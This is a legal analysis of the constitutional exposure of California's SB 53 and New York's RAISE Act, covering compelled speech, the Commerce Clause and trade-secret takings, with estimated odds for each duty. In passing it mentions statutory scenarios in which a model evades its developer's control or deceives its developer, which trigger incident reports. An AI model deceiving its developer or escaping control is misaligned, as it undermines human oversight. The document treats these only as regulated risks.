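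For commercial speech, the reviewer then asks whether the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial. If not, intermediate scrutiny applies. If so, Zauderer review may apply, but courts disagree about whether the state must be trying to prevent deception. The Second Circuit does not require that purpose, and neither did the Ninth Circuit in *CTIA*. Bernal was more cautious, and the *Sanchez* panel left open whether Zauderer review applied to emissions reports. Sokhansanj notes that the Supreme Court recently declined to revisit the question in a case about graphic cigarette warnings. For now, a careful reviewer would check whether the disclosure also survives intermediate scrutiny.

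The last question, and the least settled in law, is whether the information goes to the public or only to the government. A confidential filing seems less intrusive because the company does not have to give its customers a message. The federal appeals court in Washington gave weight to this in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), when it upheld a duty to file investment information with the Securities and Exchange Commission. But confidentiality was not enough to uphold the requirement to assess risks to children in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, or California's demand for charities' donor lists in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), although the donor case was about freedom of association and used a different test.

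Confidentiality can weaken a state's argument for intermediate scrutiny or Zauderer review. A report is usually considered commercial because it informs buyers or investors, but they never see a confidential one. The state may still have a good argument that the burden is small.

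## Do the disclosure duties violate the First Amendment?

Most of the disclosure duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably do not violate the First Amendment. Developers would struggle to overturn the duties to publish basic facts about a model, report incidents or register owners. Duties that make a company give its opinion on catastrophic risk are in serious doubt, especially the risk summaries that large frontier developers must publish with each new model. California's law is harder to defend because the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to compelled opinions in *X Corp.* and *Sanchez*.

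The percentages below are rough estimates of the chance that the federal appeals court for each state would strike down a duty, or its main part, if a developer challenged it today. They are judgments based on the precedents, and any could be off by ten points or more.

| Duty | Likely test | Risk in California | Risk in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Intermediate, possibly strict | 25% | 15% |
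| Publish basic facts about a new model | Zauderer review or intermediate | 5% | 5% |
| Publish risk summaries for a new model | Intermediate or strict | 35% | 25% |
| Send the state confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Unsettled | 20% | 15% |
| Report critical safety incidents | Unsettled | 10% | 10% |
| Notify employees of whistleblower rights | Zauderer review | 5% | No such duty |
| Register and disclose owners | Zauderer review or intermediate | No such duty | 5% |

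Lawyers who have discussed the two statutes by name mostly see a real but limited First Amendment risk. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) discuss both alongside AB 2013, California's training-data law. They think AI transparency laws remain viable, though the outcome of a challenge is becoming harder to predict. They advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect the disclosures to products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

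An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary, describes a possible federal argument that the RAISE Act forces developers to adopt "ideological" safety standards set by the state. That argument is weak because the act sets no safety standards for developers to adopt. A challenger would do better to focus on the opinions that a framework must contain.

### The framework as opinion on the state's terms

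In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit objected that California had chosen a list of contentious categories and made social media companies explain their position on each. In SB 53, California also chose the category. Developers must explain how they set thresholds for "catastrophic risk", which the legislature defined by a number of deaths, a sum of money and three kinds of scenario. In one of these, a model evades its developer's control. A developer whose executives consider that scenario unrealistic must still publish how it assesses the risk.

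The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, acknowledges that the risk from rogue or deceptive AI is "the subject of considerable disagreement among experts". A challenger would cite that line alongside *Wheat Growers*, in which scientific disagreement was enough to take a cancer warning about a weedkiller outside *Zauderer* review. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts treated cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, the same way.

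The definition of "catastrophic risk" is open to attack. NetChoice, the trade association, has objected to a similar definition in a Connecticut bill, arguing that misuse of a powerful technology is always "foreseeable" in theory, so almost any capable system could qualify. If NetChoice is right, a developer that discusses its "catastrophic risks" has to describe its product in terms it may consider misleading.

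In *AI and the First Amendment*, a panel discussion published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem was asked about laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices. He responded by discussing California's social media laws, saying that making a company state its terms in the government's language "was itself a change of their message". Andreessen Horowitz has argued against the RAISE Act. Kedem represents the drug manufacturers challenging Oregon's price-reporting law, so he has a professional interest in a broad reading of these cases.

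### The framework as an account of the company's own practices

California would answer that SB 53 requires a company to say what it does but lets the company decide what to do and how to describe it. The Assembly committee's analysis states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) likewise finds that the law does not define an adequate assessment, require a particular testing method, or bar a company from releasing a model that fails its own tests.

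A lot depends on the committee's word "whether". The statute requires developers to describe "how" they approach ten topics, which seems to imply that they have an approach to each. Suppose a skeptical developer writes that it considers loss of control too implausible to test for, and explains why. The comparison with *X Corp.* would be much weaker if the Attorney General accepted that as a valid framework, because SB 53 then wouldn't make anyone endorse the state's view of AI. It would be much stronger if the Attorney General sued because the company has no loss-of-control threshold. California could considerably reduce its legal risk by announcing that it accepts skeptical frameworks.

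The opinion in *X Corp.* also helps the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California in the xAI case, points out that the Ninth Circuit distinguished a platform's existing policies, which may be commercial speech, from its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them. Much of a safety framework, like a platform's terms of service, describes existing policies rather than opinions. Examples include a rule that two senior managers must approve each release and a practice of storing model weights on isolated servers.

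The brief is less helpful on the rest of the framework. It defends AB 2013 by stressing that the required information is mundane, but a threshold for mass-casualty weapons is not mundane. SB 53 also requires developers to give reasons justifying every material change to the framework.

Another member of the a16z panel, Willy Jay, raised a problem with relying on the company's freedom to choose its words. Jay thought challenges to government warnings were likely to be the weakest, because readers can tell the message comes from the government. A safety framework, however, reads as the company's own view, so a developer might prefer a label written by California, which it could publicly disown, to a document it must write and sign. But a company has little basis to object if it can write what it believes.

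### Is the framework commercial speech?

If a framework is commercial speech, California has to satisfy intermediate scrutiny at most. Courts in the Ninth Circuit usually ask whether the information concerns an actual or potential transaction. A hospital or bank that plans to build a service on a frontier model has an obvious interest in how the developer secures and tests it. Investors do too, since a developer that caused a disaster could face enormous liability.

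But buyers are not the main audience California had in mind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 implements, argues that public transparency makes accountability more likely through the "joint efforts of governments, media, civil society, and academic researchers". A challenger would cite this as proof that the framework is meant for public debate, where speech has full protection. The report also concedes that disclosure rules "may introduce a concern of First Amendment violation by compelling speech".

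This is a weakness, though many ordinary disclosures serve both buyers and the public. In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that Scope 1 and 2 emissions reports were commercial even though California also wanted them to reduce pollution. A court could treat a framework similarly if the state produced evidence that customers and investors use it. That evidence will matter because the legislature's own papers focus much more on catastrophes than on purchasing decisions.

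The separate duty to follow the framework governs conduct, so compelled-speech doctrine barely applies. A developer could argue that the duty restricts speech if it promised in its framework to filter a model's answers and a court regards those answers as the developer's expression. Scholars reject that premise in a Lawfare defense of SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They treat AI systems as tools for expression, with weaker protection than speech itself. The argument would be weak in any case, because the developer wrote the promise and can revise it.

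### Are statements about catastrophic risk factual and uncontroversial?

Consider three statements that might appear in a framework or a release report:

- "An outside laboratory tested the model's knowledge of virology for two weeks in May."
- "We will not release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon."
- "We believe the remaining risk is low."

The first is plainly factual. The second is a fact about company policy, although the company used judgment in choosing that policy. The third is a prediction. Experts with the same test results could disagree about it, and no one can check it directly until something goes wrong.

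The state's argument that even the third statement is uncontroversial rests on *CTIA*, in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a notice about phone radiation even though people disagreed about the danger. The notice did not force retailers to take sides, and SB 53 doesn't force developers to, since they reach their own conclusions. In *Wheat Growers*, by contrast, the state had already decided that glyphosate was known to cause cancer and wanted sellers to say so.

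*Sanchez* makes this harder to maintain. SB 261 also left companies to assess their own climate risks, and the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny because the reports would consist of predictions and value judgments on a contested subject. The judges had already explored the line between standardized factual data and judgment-driven narrative at the January hearing, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). Safety frameworks also contain a lot of judgment-driven narrative.

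SB 53 might still do better in court than SB 261, the climate law. SB 261 tied companies' reports to an outside body's recommendations and required them to predict things as remote as future legislation and damage to their reputations. SB 53 requires a company to report on its own product and the tests it chose to run. Voters also divide along party lines more clearly over climate policy than over whether a chatbot can explain how to culture a pathogen. But AI safety has become a campaign issue, and the Ninth Circuit has not said how much political disagreement makes a subject contested.

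A cautious reviewer should therefore assume that Zauderer review does not apply to a developer's conclusions about catastrophic risk. The state could still win under intermediate scrutiny if the speech is commercial.

### Reports on new models

The basic part of a release report, such as the model's languages and intended uses, is about as safe from a First Amendment challenge as a compelled disclosure can be. Customers need most of this information to use the product. The amicus brief in the xAI case argues that the intended uses of AI systems are uncontroversial, and terms of use are the kind of existing policy that the court in *X Corp.* treated as potentially commercial speech. Judge Bernal declined to block AB 2013, even though its twelve topics require more interpretation than these basic disclosures.

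The most useful precedent for the risk summaries that large developers must add is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon required drug manufacturers to explain why an expensive drug's price had risen by 10 percent or more in a year, including "all major financial and nonfinancial factors" behind the decision. The trial judge thought this made companies justify themselves on one side of a controversy and struck the requirement down. The Ninth Circuit reversed, treating the information as commercial speech because it was about a specific product on sale.

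A release report is also about a specific product, unlike a climate-risk report, which is about a whole company. If a drug maker can be required to explain why it raised a price, an AI developer can probably be required to explain how it judged a model safe enough to sell. *Stolfi* also helps support the framework requirement, since justifying a change to a safety policy resembles justifying a change to a price.

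Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, accepted the requirements to report the drug's name and price, its time on the market, its revenue and its past and foreign prices, but would have applied strict scrutiny to the requirement that the company explain its pricing strategy. A judge who took that approach to SB 53 would uphold the requirements to disclose the release date and intended uses but strike down the requirement to publish risk summaries. *Sanchez*, which also distinguished numbers from narrative, moved the Ninth Circuit somewhat closer to Bea's view without overruling *Stolfi*.

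The Supreme Court may settle the matter. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group, asked the Court in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) to review Oregon's demand for narrative reports. Oregon replied in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit had applied settled law and that no other appeals court disagreed. On 22 June the justices asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, for the government's views. Morgan (2026) explains in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* that the Court does this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term, and that it suggests real interest.

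If the Court reverses *Stolfi*, the estimate for California's risk summaries should rise above 50 percent. The government's brief will also be informative, because an administration that wants to remove burdensome state AI laws would have to take a position on when a state may require a company to explain its reasons.

### The state's interest and the fit

Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest under any test. It is harder for the state to show that publication helps. In *Sanchez*, California had studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions, whereas the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 has only evidence of the danger. It describes an MIT classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. It also describes researchers who reversed the aim of a drug-design system and generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons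 in six hours. These examples rebut the objection that the harm is purely hypothetical, which was the Court's reason for rejecting one of the notices in *NIFLA*. But they are not evidence that publishing a framework makes such harm less likely.

A challenger could again cite the state's own experts, who acknowledged the criticism that transparency alone guarantees neither accountability nor redress, and that companies may use it in place of substantive change. SB 53 partly answers this criticism by requiring companies to follow what they publish. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for frontier AI and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments. A court applying intermediate scrutiny would probably accept that mechanism as common sense, but a court applying strict scrutiny would require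 more.

The legislature has a good record on fit. The heavier duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which largely answers the concern, raised in the introduction to the a16z panel, that disclosure costs could handicap small competitors. While the bill was pending, lawmakers also made the assessments of internal use confidential instead of public and simplified the framework's required contents.

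The redaction rules also help the state's defense. A company can withhold trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and Sokhansanj describes SB 53's trade-secret protections as a "safety valve". But a company that objects to expressing an opinion cannot redact it on that ground. Very heavy redaction would also weaken the state's claim that the disclosures inform the public. In Oregon, drug manufacturers had made more than 10,500 trade-secret claims by the end of 2023, and the state had never published any of the information those claims covered.

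Bullock regards SB 53 as a light burden because every frontier developer already creates and publishes the kind of safety protocols it requires. The amicus brief in the xAI case lists recent system or model cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, along with a frontier AI framework that xAI dated 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. This suggests that even a company willing to challenge a transparency law in court found a framework tolerable. However, SB 53 took effect two days after the framework's date, so xAI may have published it to comply with the law.

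Voluntary publication is good evidence that the burden is small, but weaker evidence that the duties are constitutional, because a company that chooses to speak today keeps the right to stop. It may even hurt the state's case under strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit suggested in *Sanchez* that California could encourage voluntary climate disclosure, and a developer would argue that voluntary AI disclosure was working before the legislature intervened.

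The court also suggested direct regulation as an alternative. California could have required particular safeguards, as SB 1047 would have done, with less exposure to a compelled-speech claim, but lawmakers chose disclosure because it was lighter. If a court struck down the framework because direct regulation was available, it would, oddly, be faulting the state for regulating developers too lightly.

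### Reports that only the state reads

When a company publishes a risk assessment, customers and journalists attribute it to the company, and rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers can use it. A confidential report to the state reduces these burdens. The company avoids having to deliver an unwelcome message to its own audience, the central complaint in cases like *NIFLA*. It must still form and state a view and do the work of writing the report, and it risks the state leaking or misusing what it submits.

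*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) shows that these remaining burdens can make a disclosure requirement unconstitutional. California required charities to give the Attorney General the names and addresses of their largest donors, which the state promised to keep confidential. Two conservative groups argued that donors would stop giving if they feared exposure. The Supreme Court held the requirement unconstitutional on its face, 6–3.

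The Court was not satisfied with California's promise to keep the donor lists confidential, and had reason to doubt it, since the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online. But the decisive problem was that the requirement was broader than its purpose justified. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, yet California had almost never used the lists to detect fraud, and it could have asked a charity for its donors once it had grounds for suspicion. Chief Justice John Roberts applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to an important interest, though not to be the least restrictive option. Only two other justices joined the part of his opinion that applied this test to all compelled disclosures of this type, so it is unclear how far the test extends.

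The case makes it relevant to the analysis of SB 53 whether the state uses what it collects. The Office of Emergency Services receives quarterly summaries from a handful of companies and must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. If those staff read the summaries and follow up on alarming ones, the collection looks well designed. If the summaries go unread for five years, a developer could make the charities' argument. California would have a better answer to the suggestion that it should wait for grounds for suspicion, because an investigation that begins after a catastrophe comes too late.

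The difference in rights also favors the states. The charities relied on freedom of association, and their donors had received threats. Disclosing a developer's internal test results does not reveal anyone's political beliefs. New York's ownership filing seems closer to the charities' case because it names people, but a shareholder in an AI company has not joined a cause the way a donor to an advocacy group has.

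The test for the internal-use summaries is harder to predict. They concern models that the company may never sell, so the argument that they inform a transaction is weak. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, an account of *Stolfi* in the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, concludes that the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to government reporting only if the report contains a political or ideological statement. That reading would spare the summaries strict scrutiny, but it now looks too generous to disclosure laws, because *Sanchez* applied strict scrutiny to Scope 3 emissions figures, which are estimates of tonnage.

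California's requirement that developers send a confidential summary to a single office might survive even strict scrutiny. It is a much less restrictive way to learn about a hidden danger than compulsory publication, and the state cannot learn about unreleased models from the market.

### How incident reports compare with other safety reporting

American companies routinely report problems with their products to the government. Drug manufacturers have 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration about serious side effects that the label does not mention. Manufacturers and retailers of consumer products have 24 hours to report a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The second duty requires a judgment about danger much like the one a frontier developer makes when it decides whether it must report an incident.

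The closest parallel to catastrophic risk assessments is the worst-case estimate required of chemical plants. Federal rules from the 1990s require a plant that stores large amounts of a dangerous substance to estimate how far a toxic cloud could spread in the worst case and how many people live within that distance. The plant must therefore predict the effects of a disaster that has probably never happened there. Congress later restricted public access to the estimates because terrorists might use them, but the government kept collecting them.

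Courts will be reluctant to hold that the First Amendment forbids states to demand predictions about low-probability disasters, because that would put rules like these at risk of being struck down. The Ninth Circuit left room for such rules in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, suggesting that requiring companies to measure and report risks unrelated to disfavored speech might be acceptable.

The comparison has limits. Companies have rarely challenged these rules on free-speech grounds, so the rules' long survival does not mean courts have repeatedly upheld them. Drug manufacturers also need government approval to sell a drug, which gives them less room to object to reporting, while frontier developers need no such approval. Finally, chemical engineers have established methods for modeling a gas cloud, but methods for estimating the chance that an AI model escapes control are new and disputed.

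These limits matter little for incident reports. A developer gives the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Only the reasons call for an opinion, mainly when a model has deceived its developer and the developer must decide whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The Food and Drug Administration addresses a similar problem by letting manufacturers state that a report is not an admission that the drug caused the injury. California and New York could add the same option to their forms.

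### The ban on false or misleading statements

The ban on false or misleading statements restricts speech but does not compel it. A developer can comply by saying nothing about catastrophic risk beyond what other provisions require. The ban therefore falls outside the compelled-disclosure category, even if it is unconstitutional in some applications.

Applying the laws to false statements is usually constitutional, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. A company that advertises safety tests it never ran has no First Amendment defense. But executives also discuss catastrophic risk in essays, interviews and testimony to legislators, where they are not selling anything. Applying the laws there is harder to defend, because in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false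 statements as unprotected merely because they are false.

The good-faith exception removes most of this danger. Suppose competent staff test a model and find no sign that it can help anyone make a nerve agent. An executive then tells an interviewer that it cannot, and a month later an outside researcher proves the statement wrong. The company has not broken the law, because the executive believed the claim and had reasonable grounds for it.

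But the exception has two conditions, and a sincere but unreasonable statement fails the second. That resembles a negligence standard. In libel cases about public figures, the Supreme Court protects false statements unless the speaker knew they were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A developer penalized for a careless op-ed could argue for similar protection and might well win, but one unconstitutional application would not justify striking down the whole ban. A reasonable estimate is a 10 percent chance that a court would strike down the whole ban.

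The exception also makes the compelled disclosures easier to defend. Without it, a developer would have to publish a forecast about catastrophic risk and then face a penalty of up to $1 million if the forecast proved wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a large frontier developer in California is about to sell access to a new model. Its staff have tested whether the model helps novices plan dangerous work with a virus. Twelve of 40 volunteers produced a workable plan with the model, compared with 5 of 40 who had only a search engine. The company concludes that the risk is low because a filter will block such requests. It asks a court to block the part of SB 53 that requires it to publish a summary of the assessment.

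1. *Does the duty compel speech?* Yes. The company has to write and publish a summary of the assessment and its results.
2. *Is the speech commercial?* Probably. The summary is about one product on sale, and a university choosing a model for its biology department could use it. *Stolfi* supports the state.
3. *Is it factual and uncontroversial?* The test scores are. The conclusion that the risk is low is a prediction, so the court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to the summary as a whole.
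4. *Does the law pass?* Probably. The state has a substantial interest in preventing an epidemic, and publication lets outside experts find flaws in the test. The company chose the test, wrote the conclusion and can redact details that would help an attacker.

The company probably loses. In a second version of the case, the model, the test and the customers are the same, but the statute no longer lets developers state their own conclusion. It makes each of them rate its model as an "acceptable", "serious" or "intolerable" danger to humanity, using the state's definitions.

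The second answer changes because the company now has to rate its product on the state's scale, on a question that divides experts, and a rating of danger to humanity would do little to help the university choose a model. A court following *X Corp.* would probably call the rating noncommercial and apply strict scrutiny. California would then have to explain why it could not let developers describe the risk in their own words. The company would probably win, because the real SB 53 lets developers do that, which leaves California without a good explanation.

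This is a realistic danger in New York, where the new office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. Officials may want a standardized risk rating because it would make reports easier to compare, but it would be harder to defend under the First Amendment than anything in the current act.

### How "may compel" lowers the bar

A reviewer could accept all of these estimates and still put SB 53 in the compelled-disclosure category. On the looser reading of "may compel", any plausible constitutional doubt is enough, and a 35 percent chance that a court will strike down the risk summaries easily qualifies. Judge Bernal's finding that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning was not enough to block AB 2013, but under the looser reading it would be enough for a reviewer to list that law.

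The category also refers to laws rather than individual provisions, so one doubtful paragraph could put all of SB 53 on the list, even though a court could sever that paragraph and keep the rest. The chance that at least one of SB 53's disclosure duties fails is perhaps 40 percent, which is higher than the chance for any single duty. It is not much higher than 35 percent because the same objection to compelled opinions threatens the framework and both kinds of risk summary, so a court would tend to uphold them all or strike them all down. For the RAISE Act, 30 percent seems reasonable.

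Neither statute qualifies under current precedent on the strict reading, which requires an actual violation, though SB 53 is close enough that a Supreme Court decision against Oregon could change that. A reviewer applying the strict reading can still consider demands that have not yet been made. For example, the Secretary could cite New York's rulemaking power to argue that the RAISE Act "may compel" a state-defined risk rating. But the act does not mention such a rating, and by that reasoning almost any law that lets an agency request information would qualify.

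## Other constitutional objections to the two laws

Objections based on interstate commerce, trade secrets and vagueness are weaker than the First Amendment objection to the risk summaries. The order invites the Task Force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win in 2023. Developers may redact trade secrets, which removes most of the property claim based on them. The vaguest phrase in either law affects only one kind of incident report.

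### The dormant Commerce Clause after *Ross*

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court calls it a "further, negative command". The law firm wrote the memo for an industry group nine days before Trump signed the order.

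A state law most clearly violates the dormant Commerce Clause when it discriminates against businesses from other states. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose the same duties on in-state and out-of-state developers, and several of the largest developers are based in California. New York's exemption for academic research looks discriminatory, because it appears to cover only colleges and universities in the state. A university elsewhere that trained a frontier model could object, but few could afford to train one, and a court could fix the problem by extending the exemption to out-of-state universities.

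A law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona would have made a cantaloupe grower build a $200,000 packing shed in the state, mainly so that buyers would know the fruit came from Arizona. Older cases also suggested that a state may not control business conducted entirely outside its borders.

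The Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. California imports almost all of its pork, so the costs fell mainly on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. No justice accepted that rule. The Court read the older cases as condemning states that tied local prices to prices elsewhere to favor their own residents. Denning's (2023) commentary on the case, published by the Cato Institute, is subtitled "Extraterritoriality Is Dead".

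The producers also lost under *Pike*, but only narrowly. Six justices wanted to keep the test, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of those five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against them because she thought courts could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral and health interests. Heavy compliance costs can therefore still matter, but a developer would have to persuade a judge like Barrett that courts can weigh those costs against a lower chance of mass death.

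### a16z's argument and the replies

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make the fullest Commerce Clause argument against frontier AI laws in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has a financial interest in the outcome. They argue that AI developers lack the choices that helped save the pork law. A farmer could leave the California market, raise some pigs separately for that market, or pass the cost on to customers. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot keep the model out of New York, and a company that gives its chatbot away has no price to raise. Nor can a developer satisfy the law with a safety document that covers risks in only one state.

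Perault and Ramaswamy wrote in September 2025, when the RAISE Act still barred some deployments, and did not discuss SB 53. *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, which a16z published later, does discuss California's law. New York's amendments have considerably weakened Perault and Ramaswamy's argument. They were mainly concerned that the rules would overwhelm small companies or stop them from releasing a model, but the amendments removed the deployment bar and limited the heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

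Their point about separate safety documents still applies after the amendments. An essay for the Harvard Law Review answers this kind of Commerce Clause argument by saying that modern platforms can tailor their products to each state's law, and that the order relies on outdated assumptions about technological uniformity. That is a good answer to challenges against rules on what a chatbot may do in a particular state, because a company can apply those rules by location, but it is less helpful here because a safety framework describes a model that is usually the same everywhere. A better reply is that the company has to write the framework only once. Letting people in Texas read it costs nothing extra, and SB 53 doesn't change the terms on which a Texan can buy the model.

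The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that *Ross* should not decide the question because AI is more closely tied to interstate commerce than pork is. But nearly all the pork in *Ross* crossed a state line. A challenger has to show that the law burdens interstate commerce, not just that the industry is national.

### Developers with no business in the state

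Under the pork farmers' case, a company cannot avoid a state's law just by having its headquarters elsewhere. The harder case is a developer that does no business in the state. Perault and Ramaswamy give the example of an out-of-state company that releases an open model, which someone else then uses to offer a service in New York. Because the RAISE Act covers models deployed at least partly in New York, the developer might have duties there without having chosen to enter the market. SB 53 has no similar geographic limit in its text, though California courts generally presume that the state's laws do not apply to conduct outside the state.

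Some precedent would help this developer. Perault and Ramaswamy note that in 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a Minnesota drug-pricing law. The law controlled the price of sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside Minnesota if the drug later reached a consumer in the state. In 2015, before *Ross*, the Ninth Circuit struck down part of a California law that made art sellers pay royalties to artists, because it covered sales in other states whenever the seller lived in California. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) adds that even the constitutional source of the rule remains unsettled.

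Both of those laws changed the terms of an out-of-state sale, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. The developer would also have to show that it has no customers, staff or contracts in the state, which would be unusual for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. If the developer won, the court could exempt that company and leave the law in force for everyone else.

Perault and Ramaswamy also object that New York's coverage threshold depended on spending in other states. The current thresholds still count computing and revenue wherever they occur. But laws often use a company's total size to decide whether it must comply. California's climate disclosure laws do this, and the trial judge in the challenge to those laws dismissed the business groups' Commerce Clause claim in February 2025, before the Ninth Circuit ruled on compelled speech.

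### Evidence of burden

The best evidence would be two state laws that a company cannot obey at once. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver going from one state to the other would have had to stop and change them. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. *Dormant Commerce Clause*, an article on state antitrust bills, notes that *Pike* challenges to neutral laws have done best in transportation and national sports leagues, where the burden of state-by-state regulation is easier to picture.

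SB 53 and the RAISE Act differ, but they do not conflict in this way. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline, and a framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy California. Illinois will require outside evaluations starting in 2027, but neither California nor New York forbids them. Laws in more states could still make the total cost of compliance high, but a challenger would have to measure the extra cost of each law rather than the company's total safety spending.

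The producers in *Ross* lost even though they had an estimate that the pork law would raise production costs by 9.2 percent, or roughly $290 million to $350 million in total. Perault and Ramaswamy's figures come from other laws. For instance, they cite a study of Europe's privacy law that found profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones. That law covers businesses of every size that handle personal data, so the study is weak evidence of how a framework duty would affect a few of the richest AI developers. The frontier developers' own accounts would be more useful, particularly the hours that staff spent on SB 53 beyond the safety reporting they already did.

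The challenger would also have to dispute the laws' benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that paperwork does not make models safer, since a malicious developer could complete every form and still release a dangerous product. This is a fair criticism of disclosure alone, but it overlooks the duty to follow the framework. Courts applying *Pike* also do not usually require a state to prove that a safety law works.

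Even the International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which criticizes states for imposing their preferences on the national economy, concedes "a clear trend of judicial reticence". The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a separate test for laws that structurally obstruct interstate commerce, based on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State had refused to let a man run a bus line between Seattle and Portland because it thought the route had enough service. New York's registration requirement slightly resembles this, because a large developer must file before it deploys a model. But the act does not let officials reject a company because they think the market already has enough service.

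Overall, there is perhaps a 5 percent chance that a Commerce Clause challenge would defeat either law as a whole.

### Trade secrets as property

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment prohibits the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and it also binds the states. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given research data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. From 1972 to 1978, federal law promised to keep trade secrets in such data confidential, so the Court held that revealing trade secrets submitted in those years could be a taking. Revealing data submitted after 1978 would not be a taking, because Monsanto knew the agency could disclose it and chose to seek approval anyway.

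*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more helpful to companies. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of weight and allowed the state to publish the lists. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, held that this was an unconstitutional taking because the recipes were valuable secrets and the state had not shown that publishing them in full would do much for public health. The lead opinion also rejected the argument that permission to sell a lawful product was a fair exchange for the recipes.

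Courts usually weigh three factors in these cases: the economic harm to the owner, the purpose and nature of the government's action, and whether the owner reasonably expected to keep the secret when it invested. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) applies these factors to AB 2013, the training-data law. xAI's best point is that AB 2013 covers models released as far back as 2022, before California passed the law. The main weakness in its case is that a high-level summary may contain no secret. For example, a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. xAI also argued that the law is an outright appropriation, which would make the balancing test unnecessary, but Hattingh knows of no case in which that theory has succeeded for trade secrets.

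Judge Bernal rejected the takings claim at the preliminary stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The day after it sued, xAI had also posted a limited disclosure that it said revealed no secrets. According to Popular AI, xAI argues on appeal that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

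Drug manufacturers had a similar problem in *Stolfi*. They challenged on its face Oregon's power to publish their trade secrets when the state finds that the public interest requires it. Part of the Appeal explains that their takings claim failed because they had to show that essentially every such disclosure would be a taking. Even Judge Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed with the Ninth Circuit majority on this point. PhRMA (2026) has petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning a manufacturer "can never assert takings claims", so the law could still change.

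A takings claim against SB 53 or the RAISE Act would be harder to win than xAI's claim against AB 2013, because both laws let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and AB 2013 does not. Hattingh adds that the public has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in learning about training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* likewise predicts that a takings victory for xAI would threaten other transparency laws less than a free-speech victory would. A challenger would need to identify a valuable secret, prove it had protected that secret, and point to a duty that exposes it despite the right to redact. A takings claim probably has less than a 5 percent chance of defeating a publication duty.

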